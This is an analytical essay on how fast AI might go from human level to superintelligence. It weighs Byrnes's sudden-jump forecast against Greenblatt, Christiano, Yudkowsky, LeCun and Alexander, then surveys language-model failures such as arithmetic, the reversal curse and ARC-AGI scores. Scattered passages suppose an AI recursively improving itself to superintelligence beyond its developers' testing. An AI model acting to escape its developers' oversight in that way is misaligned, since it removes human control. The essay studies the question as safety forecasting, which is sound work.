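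Byrnes bases his guess on his views about which computations the brain performs. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says these take fewer operations per second than one good graphics chip can perform. But one reader of the 2025 essay puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 15 times what Byrnes allows for training. If that is right, the new method would have to learn with less computation than the brain uses. Another reader objects that operations per second are the wrong measure, because the brain's advantage is the communication across its enormous number of connections, which today's chips handle badly.

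Byrnes gives one argument for ignoring today's trends. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, follow different curves of performance against computation, so a very different method could follow yet another curve. This is true, but the new curve is unknown, and the argument gives no reason to expect a thousandfold saving in computation.

If the estimate is right, it is the strongest reason to expect a jump. New inventions normally spread slowly because someone has to raise money and build factories. In this case, the companies that train language models would already have built the hardware. Byrnes expects that when the method arrives, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems at human speed. By his figures, the computation used to train GPT-4 could train a thousand of the new systems from scratch.

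This compute overhang could make the step from human to superhuman ability very short. In the interview, Byrnes said that if human-level AI is possible, so is the same AI running a hundred times faster, and so are a million copies that share their thoughts directly. He already counts that as superintelligence. Getting there would take no further discovery, only chips that would already exist.

Cheap training would also remove the usual reasons to release early versions. A team that needs only a few chips doesn't have to show revenue to investors, and its engineers could work on a much better model instead of preparing the current one for customers. Byrnes therefore expects that the new AI may reach superintelligence while its developers are still testing it. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method is known.

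The argument weakens quickly if the estimate is too low. If each human-level system needed its own large data centre, only a few could run at once, and growth would again depend on building more data centres. The spare chips could also make a sudden jump less likely. As the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, they would let somebody run a cruder, less efficient version of the method earlier.

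### Why so little research would remain

Once an AI has human-level understanding, developers can easily improve it in many ways, such as making it larger or faster, giving it more curiosity, or copying it and merging what the copies have learned. Paul Christiano would expect developers to use these advantages earlier, which would keep progress smooth. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck allowed the method to produce impressive early results but then kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they would by then understand the brain well enough to use some 100,000 papers on its details.

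One reader suggested that the brain's algorithm may consist of something like twenty separate inventions, because evolution improves things by small steps, each of which has to be useful. Researchers might find a few, get a weak or very expensive human-level AI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a partial version might well work, but it would still count as unimpressive because it wouldn't do anything that language models can't. He thought nearly all the inventions would have to be in place before anyone took notice.

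The reply makes the claim consistent but not likely. It requires the last few inventions to carry the method both past language models and to superintelligence, and nothing in the argument shows that the same few would do both. Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck, but that is weak evidence about a machine nobody has designed.

He looked for firmer evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he takes the view that researchers who attempt something soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to an enormous gain. Drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that better core algorithms have made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018, not counting the transformer itself and getting its settings right.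 Much of the remaining improvement came from better data or from tuning programs to particular chips. If that is typical, a team that finds the right new method won't have many further discoveries to make.

Byrnes says this evidence is not terribly strong and that he is far from an expert. He thinks his case is stronger than the comparison suggests, because the new method wouldn't depend on collecting better text and its small training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly. But his estimate covers only how efficiently developers do the same thing. It leaves out reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to handle images, which he lists separately as important changes. Language models first impressed people years ago, and developers have done much work on them since. Byrnes can attribute that long effort to the limits of imitation, but then the history of language models offers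 little guidance about his new method in either direction.

### A jump without self-improvement

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further gain takes. Neither has a unit of measurement, so the formula can't be used to predict a date, but it does show that a takeoff can be fast either because optimization power is high or because recalcitrance is low.

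In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff is fast because research effort grows faster than the difficulty of improving AI. If the difficulty tripled while the effort grew ninefold, progress would be three times as fast. Byrnes's argument doesn't rely on growing research effort. He expects improving AI to be easy once researchers have the right method, at least from its first impressive results up to superintelligence. If that took 30 person-years of work, fifteen people could do it in two years. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

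Byrnes disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea of an intelligence explosion. As Byrnes reads *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so, so an AI would become far better than people at AI research and rapidly improve itself. Byrnes agrees that this could happen, but thinks it would come too late to matter much. In his view, an AI that good at research would get its skill from a general competence that made it just as good at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the end of a transition that was already short.

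If a takeoff comes from AI systems speeding up their own development, outsiders may see early signs of it in measurements such as METR's study of Anthropic. Those measurements would not reveal a takeoff coming from a small group working on a different method.

Byrnes thinks that, at the short end of his range, a single training run could take the new AI past both thresholds in the same week. The AI might still know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, because the subject had never come up in training. But after a day of reading and experimenting, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study, it would understand the subject better than any human expert. He thinks developers who chose to go slowly could delay the passage between the thresholds by months at best, and only if they had a large lead and kept the method secret.

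A sudden jump need not come soon. In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He defends the early end by pointing out that it took five years to get from the first language models, which he dates to 2018, to GPT-4.

### Why nobody has found it yet

If such a powerful method were possible, somebody would probably have found it by now, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. They are poor comparisons, because nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for these inventions.

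His mathematical examples are better evidence that an idea can be hard to find but easy to state. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize for its proof, has gone unproven for well over a century, but the proof could still turn out to be short. Researchers were also confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a fairly simple framework. The brain shows that at least one important idea about learning remains to be found, but the failure to find it in decades of expensive research is a reason to doubt that anyone will find it soon.

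Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before a new method does. Byrnes doesn't think they will, even with images, reinforcement learning, better tools or anything else. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he says he is withholding his detailed reasons because, if they are right, publishing them could help someone build the dangerous system sooner. That is a decent motive, but nobody else can check the premise on which the rest of his argument depends. He also expects language models to help researchers find the new method only as much as good software or a search engine does. He thinks the jump would still follow even if they found it themselves.

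### What Byrnes has revised

When Byrnes wrote about a plateau in 2023, he assumed in a footnote that language models would either level off soon or win the race to transformative AI. They have done neither so far, and the absence of a general slowdown counts against the plateau claim. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" but kept the narrower claim that language models will always be bad at certain important things. This claim describes his view better but is harder to test, because people first have to agree on what the important things are.

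In the interview, Byrnes argues that language models struggle to keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas over long periods, because their weights stay fixed while they work. If millions of them spent thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world but no new training data, he doesn't believe they would develop science as humans did. Nobody can run that experiment, but he also suggests smaller ones. He expects a model to be worse than the human inventor at using a complicated programming language developed privately over a year, and to be bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot with a joystick after a month of practice without reinforcement learning.

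On Doom Debates he also conceded that the present abilities of language models would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier, though he had never had a firm view of how far they would get. He thought people should be impressed by Dario Amodei's record of predicting those abilities. He had no strong opinion on how many jobs the models would replace. He still expected the next method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less, with or without self-improvement.

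Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less certain than Byrnes about language models. Because their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns about the companies that build these models, some readers assumed that they expected larger models to become superintelligent. On the book's website, they say that this isn't clear. Researchers keep finding ways around the old limitations, and if language models do fall short, another approach may reach superintelligence soon. They write about language models because these are the approach that works at present, and because studying them shows how little anyone understands about the minds that developers are creating. Their warning therefore doesn't depend on who is right about the limits of language models, but Byrnes's forecast does, because a later method can't take the world by surprise with superintelligence if language models reach it first.

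## The view that a new method is needed but will not bring a sudden jump

Many people agree with Byrnes that language models lack something important, but don't expect its discovery to take the world by surprise. Some think the new method is a long way off or will take years to mature. Others accept that it could come soon, but think it will be weak and expensive at first and will join the trend that language models already follow. A person can hold either view without the other, and the arguments for them are largely different.

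### What LeCun thinks is missing

The computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build an alternative to language models. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He advises researchers not to work on language models. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his list of what AI needs instead: models of the world learned from the senses, consistent memory, the ability to plan and reason, and safety built into the design rather than added by fine-tuning.

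His main argument, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports it, is that predicting the next word of a sentence is manageable but predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. In a film of a tree in the wind, for example, nobody can work out where each leaf will be a second later, so a model that has to draw every leaf must make most of them up. LeCun says video generators do this. His alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), turns the video into an abstract description and predicts only the description of what follows, so it can ignore the leaves and still predict that the tree will be there. He says that AMI's models of this kind can already flag physically impossible events in a video.

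Despite its name, JEPA mainly changes the training objective, so LeCun is objecting to the learning method rather than to the transformer specifically. His argument is also less decisive than he suggests, because language models learn a great deal from text even though it too is full of unpredictable detail. That detail is why their loss can never reach zero. LeCun needs the stronger claim that video contains so much unpredictable detail that models can't learn much from the rest.

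LeCun supports this by pointing to what AI still can't do. At Davos in January, he said language models have succeeded because "language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves anywhere without human help. These gaps are real, and better scores in mathematics or programming don't count against his view, since he grants that models are good at both. But AI research consists largely of reading, writing and programming. LeCun could be right about robots, and language models could still become good enough at research to help find what he says is missing.

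LeCun's diagnosis doesn't settle how fast a replacement for language models would improve. Progress might be slow if a world model learned from video had to practise on real machines, but quick if it could learn from existing recordings. Byrnes forecasts that the right method will stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence. LeCun's funding bears on that forecast, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, which shows that investors will pay for an alternative well before it overtakes language models. Byrnes could answer that these investors have picked the wrong alternative.

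### How far back the mistake goes

Critics who reject language models disagree about how much of current AI to keep. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may still come from deep learning, whereas Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Scott Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, the transformer of 2017, and a more distant one, the deep learning of about 2010. Critics who say human-level AI needs a new method are saying that it will branch off somewhere on this tree, and they should say where. Alexander thinks human-level AI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

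An online critic of the transformer makes a different complaint, which leads more directly to a slow forecast. The critic concedes that almost any network would become superintelligent if it were large enough. But what the critic calls deep thinking requires a great deal of exploration, because the number of possible approaches to a truly new problem grows exponentially with the number of steps. Language models explore mostly during training, and hardly at all when they answer a question. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had to play a huge number of games against itself to learn which moves in Go were worth considering, and Go was an easy case because a computer can simulate it perfectly. Most important problems can't be simulated that way, and what a system learns from exploring one may not help with the next. The critic therefore thinks that a machine able to solve deep problems in general will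 be very expensive even to run, and is more than ten years away.

If that is right, there can't be much of a jump, because the search would still take resources even with a new idea. One opponent pointed out that a chain of thought already lets models make progress they can't make in a single forward pass, and that if this isn't enough, companies will soon notice and spend heavily on networks that feed their internal results back into themselves. The critic replied that such networks would help but wouldn't be enough.

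The human brain makes the critic's pessimism harder to accept. People solve new problems in science without a simulator and with modest energy, so either the search is less hopeless than the critic claims or there are ways of learning from one problem that carry over to others. The critic also wrote that language models have made basically no progress at deep thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs they now draft.

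### How long the wait might be

Alexander estimates how long critics should expect to wait for their new method using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old and deep learning is sixteen, so an advance as important as the transformer should come in about nine years, and one as important as deep learning in about sixteen. These are median estimates, and he gives a 25% chance of the smaller advance within three years and of the larger within five. People who expect language models to suffice often name similar dates for human-level AI, so he concludes that needing a new method is no reason to relax.

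Alexander gives these results without a derivation, but there is a short one. Suppose that today is a random moment in the interval between two great advances, and let u be the fraction of the interval that has already passed. If a years have passed, the whole interval lasts a/u years. The wait will exceed another t years if a/u is greater than a + t, which happens when u is less than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1:

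chance of waiting more than t years = a / (a + t)

With a = 9 and t = 3, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25%. The same formula gives the other values in the range.

| Chance that the advance has come | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
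| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

The rule that gives a one-in-four chance of a new transformer within three years also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27. Alexander thinks such long waits are less likely than the rule implies. He accepts that ideas get harder to find, but thinks growing fields usually add enough researchers to compensate. He also thinks AI research is growing unusually fast and will soon have AI systems contributing to it.

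The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a random moment. In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, the formula gave an 89% chance of an equal advance by 2026, and by Alexander's own count none has come. One miss doesn't refute a rule of thumb, but it shows how unreliable the rule can be just after a breakthrough. People also tend to ask when the next breakthrough will come when they have some reason to, so the moment isn't random.

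Another way to test the estimate is to drop Lindy's law and assume that advances arrive at a constant average rate, however long ago the last one was. At one every nine years, the chance of an advance within three years is 28%, close to Alexander's figure. But the landmarks he lists include the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. The gaps between these three average 25 years, which lowers the chance to 11%. The choice of events therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

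Also, the next great advance might not fix the flaw that critics complain of. If only half the advances as big as the transformer would fix it, Alexander's 25% falls to about 13%. That is still far too high to ignore, which is enough to support his claim that a new method could come soon. But it gives weaker support to his further claim that needing one might hardly delay human-level AI.

### Why switching methods might not cause a jump

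Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. Alexander argues that most of that time was spent building up computing power. Since that computing power now exists, he thinks a laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes predicts that this stock of chips will lead to a sudden jump. Alexander instead expects progress to continue at the old rate, because companies have little reason to risk money on another method while language models still improve with extra computation. When that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try alternatives that researchers already have, after which scaling would resume with whichever works.

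This argument holds only if laboratories adopt the new method soon after it begins to outperform the old one. Suppose that the reducible loss of today's language models falls as a power of computation with an exponent of 0.093, and that a new method does worse on small budgets but has an exponent of 0.154. At some amount of computation, the two methods perform equally well. A laboratory that switches there sees no jump, but its progress is faster from then on. If nobody discovers the new method until laboratories are using a thousand times more computation than that, switching cuts the reducible loss by about 34% at once. The old method would have needed roughly 90 times more computation to achieve the same cut, or about two years of growth at the tenfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

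Alexander's account therefore holds if the right idea already exists when laboratories need it. If it doesn't, they may find it late, and the later they find it, the bigger the jump. A method that beat language models even on small budgets could overtake them as soon as somebody thought of it, without budgets having to grow first.

### Christiano's argument that worse versions come first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* gives a more general reason for expecting continuity. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers it almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano forecasts that the world economy will double over four years before it ever doubles in one. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so yearly growth would rise from about 3% to 19% and only later to 100%. This view is called "slow takeoff",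 which is slightly misleading because AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived.

The argument assumes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so a slightly less capable AI will come before an extremely capable one. It also assumes that the slightly less capable AI would have nearly as large an effect. Christiano adds that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

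None of this depends on language models, so it would also apply to a new method. Christiano considers whether intelligence has a secret ingredient that would suddenly turn a useless AI into a powerful one. He thinks technologies seldom work this way, and sees no reason for AI to be an exception. He regards the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best evidence against his view, since their brains are similar but only humans build spacecraft. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even an early AI as useful as they can.

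Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology come first, but he denies that they must matter. A precursor may have 95% of the technology and almost none of the effect, and it may come five days before the full version as easily as five years. His example is a nuclear pile, in which each fission sets off others. If each sets off 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 rounds less than a ten-thousandth of the original activity is left. If each sets off 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, and after 10,000 rounds the activity is over 20,000 times what it was. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold after a very small change in design.

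He also doubts that weaker AI, even if impressive, would noticeably raise economic growth. An AI able to build houses cheaply would run into the laws that already stop people from building them. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by the size of the economy, but it doesn't show that ability itself would jump. The threshold argument shows that continuous improvement in the design needn't produce continuous improvement in ability, so the first premise alone doesn't establish Christiano's conclusion. But it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky's case for one relies heavily on the chimpanzees.

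AI's usefulness could jump even if its ability improves gradually. A commenter on the exchange between Greenblatt and Byrnes notes that where mistakes have serious consequences, people will keep checking an AI's work as it slowly improves. Demand for their labour then disappears almost at once when the AI becomes reliable enough to work unchecked. Christiano isn't certain of his conclusion, and has put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30%.

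In 2023 Christiano argued with Byrnes over whether AI's earnings could test the disagreement. Christiano said that on the fast view, AI should earn relatively little before takeoff, perhaps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Someone who gave each tenfold step equal weight would have to rule out half the range once earnings passed $10 billion. Byrnes denied that this was his prediction. He said translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so everyone should have expected AI to earn billions without being anywhere near human level. He thought language models might become as important as the internet and then level off. Christiano asked what principle would allow AI to be worth $1 trillion but not $10 trillion, and Byrnes said he would have to think about where the plateau was.

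### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt applied Christiano's reasoning to Byrnes's new method in a reply to the 2025 essay. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that scaled-up language models, including ones trained by reinforcement learning, will have been the main route to it. His very rough figure for superintelligence is 30%. So he thinks a new method will probably matter at some point, but he does not expect a small group to make a sudden leap. He gives about a 3% chance to the extreme case in which a team with fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks.

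Greenblatt expects the new method to be inefficient when it first works. An early version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Using the estimate of 3 × 10^23 operations for a lifetime, that comes to 3 × 10^26, or about 15 times what GPT-4 took to train. Only an organisation with a large cluster could do this. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Better algorithms would then gradually reduce the computation needed, and this is the bottleneck that Byrnes said he couldn't find.

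Byrnes argued that the method must be simple. Greenblatt answers that a simple method can still take a long time to get right. He thinks much of what makes modern language models work would fit into a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to learn what to put in it. He also suspects the brain is much more complicated than a language model. Byrnes thinks people overstate the brain's complexity, and neither persuaded the other on this point.

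Greenblatt and Byrnes argued longest about imitation. Greenblatt proposed that developers could mix the new method with language models, or use 10^26 operations to train it on the best human text. This would make early versions useful sooner, at a lower level of general ability, and so smooth the takeoff. Byrnes replied by imagining a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects it would hinder her learning, although being able to predict what Bob would say would help. He therefore thinks any system that includes imitation would be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

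Greenblatt said that this wasn't what he had in mind. He argued that language models trained on random code get better at many things besides repeating code, and that people learn by imitation too. Developers only need some way to get value from the data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't use it immediately. His position seems more plausible, because today's reasoning models already combine imitation with later reinforcement learning, and this works. But the evidence comes from transformers, and nobody can test the combination on a method that doesn't exist. Byrnes's thought experiment has the same weakness, since a reflex that takes over Alice's speech is about the crudest way to use Bob's knowledge.

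Byrnes also argued, as a fallback, that if mixing in imitation produces something no better than a language model, that stage comes before his 0 to 30 person-years begin and so doesn't count against his estimate.

One reader suggested that evolution built the brain from separately useful inventions, so finding a few of them should give a weaker AI that still works. The reader had already conceded that one of evolution's steps might supply most of the benefit. Another objection was that people who copy a finished machine don't follow its history. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The evolutionary argument therefore shows that useful partial versions exist, but not that researchers will find them on the way.

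Greenblatt and Byrnes also differ over how an AI would learn a new job, such as running a restaurant. Byrnes says that people who expect language models to keep improving imagine a research project, in which developers collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for the AI to practise in. He objects that no human owner learns that way and that for many jobs the data don't exist. An AI with the new method, he says, would work out the job for itself. Greenblatt expects that smart enough AI systems will manage without such projects but will often use them anyway, because once one system learns a skill, every copy has it. He argues that if the projects are quick and cheap, the difference hardly affects takeoff. Byrnes agrees, but doubts that the projects will be quick and cheap.

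Byrnes may have conceded more than he intended with his analogy to Go. Greenblatt had noted that programs took years to climb through the human range at the game. Byrnes compared language models to those older programs and the new method to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that on this comparison language models would do a substantial share of human work before the new method appeared, and the new method would then need vast computing resources and a year or two to beat the best people. That is very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world. Byrnes's own definition also implies that the jump gets smaller as language models improve, because he starts timing it only when the new method does something they can't.

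The exchange stopped at the question of what developers had changed since 2019 to get the same results from less computation. Byrnes asked this after beginning an answer about the pace of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt said that much of this was secret and that nobody understood the improvements after GPT-3 very well. Without that history, neither could show whether a new method would spend a long time in its inefficient stage, as Greenblatt expected, or pass through it quickly, as Byrnes did. Byrnes also hadn't shown that the same last discoveries would be enough both to overtake language models and to reach superintelligence. Greenblatt had assumed that an early version would be good enough at something for a company to spend a fortune running it.

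Greenblatt's and Byrnes's forecasts overlap more than one would expect from their argument. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, depending on where one starts counting, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes's upper limit is two years. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that, before AI systems can fully automate AI research, a new method or a sudden improvement in algorithms will bring at least two years' worth of progress at once. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

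## Which failures have shrunk and which remain

Byrnes's forecast assumes that language models will keep failing at something important. Past failures are hard to use as evidence for or against this because developers usually change several things at once, which also makes METR's time horizons hard to interpret. When a new model succeeds where its predecessor failed, that is evidence for scale only if scale was the main thing that changed.

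A few comparisons that come close to isolating one cause suggest that pretraining larger models was enough to overcome some early failures. Most of the famous later failures shrank after developers trained the same kind of network differently, let it reason for longer, or gave it better software. Other failures remain in late 2026.

### Failures that larger models overcame

Arithmetic in GPT-3 is the clearest case of a failure that shrank as models grew. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model, compared eight versions with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All had nearly the same design and were trained on the same text, so only size could explain the differences in their scores. After a few worked examples, the version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and the largest version did so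 every time. But the largest version still failed more often as the numbers got longer, scoring 80% on three-digit addition, about 25% with four digits and about 10% with five.

Pretraining alone looked less impressive five years later. Carlini points to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 without training it to write long chains of thought. He judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark, although it was far more expensive. Over the same months, reinforcement learning was producing large gains in mathematics and programming. One disappointing model doesn't prove that pretraining had stopped working, but it makes pretraining an unlikely cause of the progress that followed.

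### Multiplication and reversed facts

Multiplication was harder for language models than addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on problems that combine many small steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on a very large set of solved multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in that set but failed on larger ones, even when the examples included the working. The paper concluded that the model was matching fragments of calculations from its training data and had not learned the general procedure.

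They also argued that errors must build up. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, then:

chance that all n steps are right = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of error at each step and never notices its mistakes, it completes 30 steps correctly 55% of the time and 100 steps only 13% of the time. Reasoning models can do better because they often check their work and correct mistakes.

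A change in training later removed much of the failure. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, to write out every step of a multiplication. They then removed the written steps a few at a time until it gave the answer directly. The model reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits by four. This shows that neither model size nor the transformer architecture was the obstacle at these lengths. It doesn't refute the finding in *Faith and Fate* about problems larger than those seen in training, because this model had trained on nine-digit problems.

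Another well-known failure is that models can learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Larger models did no better. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

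The celebrity test is the weaker evidence of the two, since far more text mentions Tom Cruise than his mother. The test with invented names avoids that problem. But the failure affects only what a model has stored in its weights. A model can easily reverse a statement in its input.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) largely removed the reversal curse by also training models on text with the word order reversed. Adding parameters had not helped with this defect in the learning method, but fixing most of it took only a small change to the training, not a new paradigm.

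### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test to expose weaknesses he thought scaling would not fix. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test should give little credit for stored knowledge. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows small coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A puzzle typically has two to six examples, and the rule differs from one puzzle to the next, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

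For four years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76%. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, responded in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that "architecture is everything", and that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to that score. It used "architecture" loosely, since the only changes OpenAI is known to have made were to the training and the length of the reasoning. The result is therefore evidence against larger pretraining runs as a remedy, but not against transformers. Even in the cheaper setting, o3 cost $27 a puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5.

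ARC Prize announced a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later. In the games, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, and plan. The final column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Early scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
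| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% for the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computation | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% for the leading models at launch | 100% |

A high score on one test did not reliably predict a high score on the next. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of games. This supports Chollet's view, since a system with general skill at learning should have done better on the games. But the gap closed within months.

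Solving most of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles turned out not to require scale. Cognizant's researchers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into a transformer with only 75 million parameters and trained it on ARC puzzles alone, which took a little over four hours on one chip. They report that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set. The same approach reached only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no neural network, for $0.000035 per puzzle. A narrow method that suits small grids can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-1, and a low score never proved that a system was unintelligent in general.

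### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test on ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two tests used the same model but different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that sends a model the state of the game and carries out the model's moves.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the history with a summary when the history gets too long.

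| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and hardly any with OpenAI's features. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the standard test, the model may have used most of its reasoning to rediscover what it had already found. That would also explain why the runs with OpenAI's features needed 49% fewer tokens on the games solved with both harnesses.

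OpenAI had already made this argument about the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. With the reasoning kept and older material summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

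The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the other is better for finding out what a network needs to play the games, because a person taking the test doesn't forget the reasoning behind each move. Astra's weights and architecture were the same for both scores, so the roughly 37-point difference can't come from a limit in either.

Better software explains only part of the improvement. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the eight weeks between Sol and Astra. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra's score on the hidden ones. The model itself improved a great deal, but these tests can't show whether that came from larger pretraining, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* attributes more of the improvement to software,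 claiming that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% on the leaderboard, reached 99.95% in Strands Agents' own harness. This is a vendor's advertisement for its product and deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

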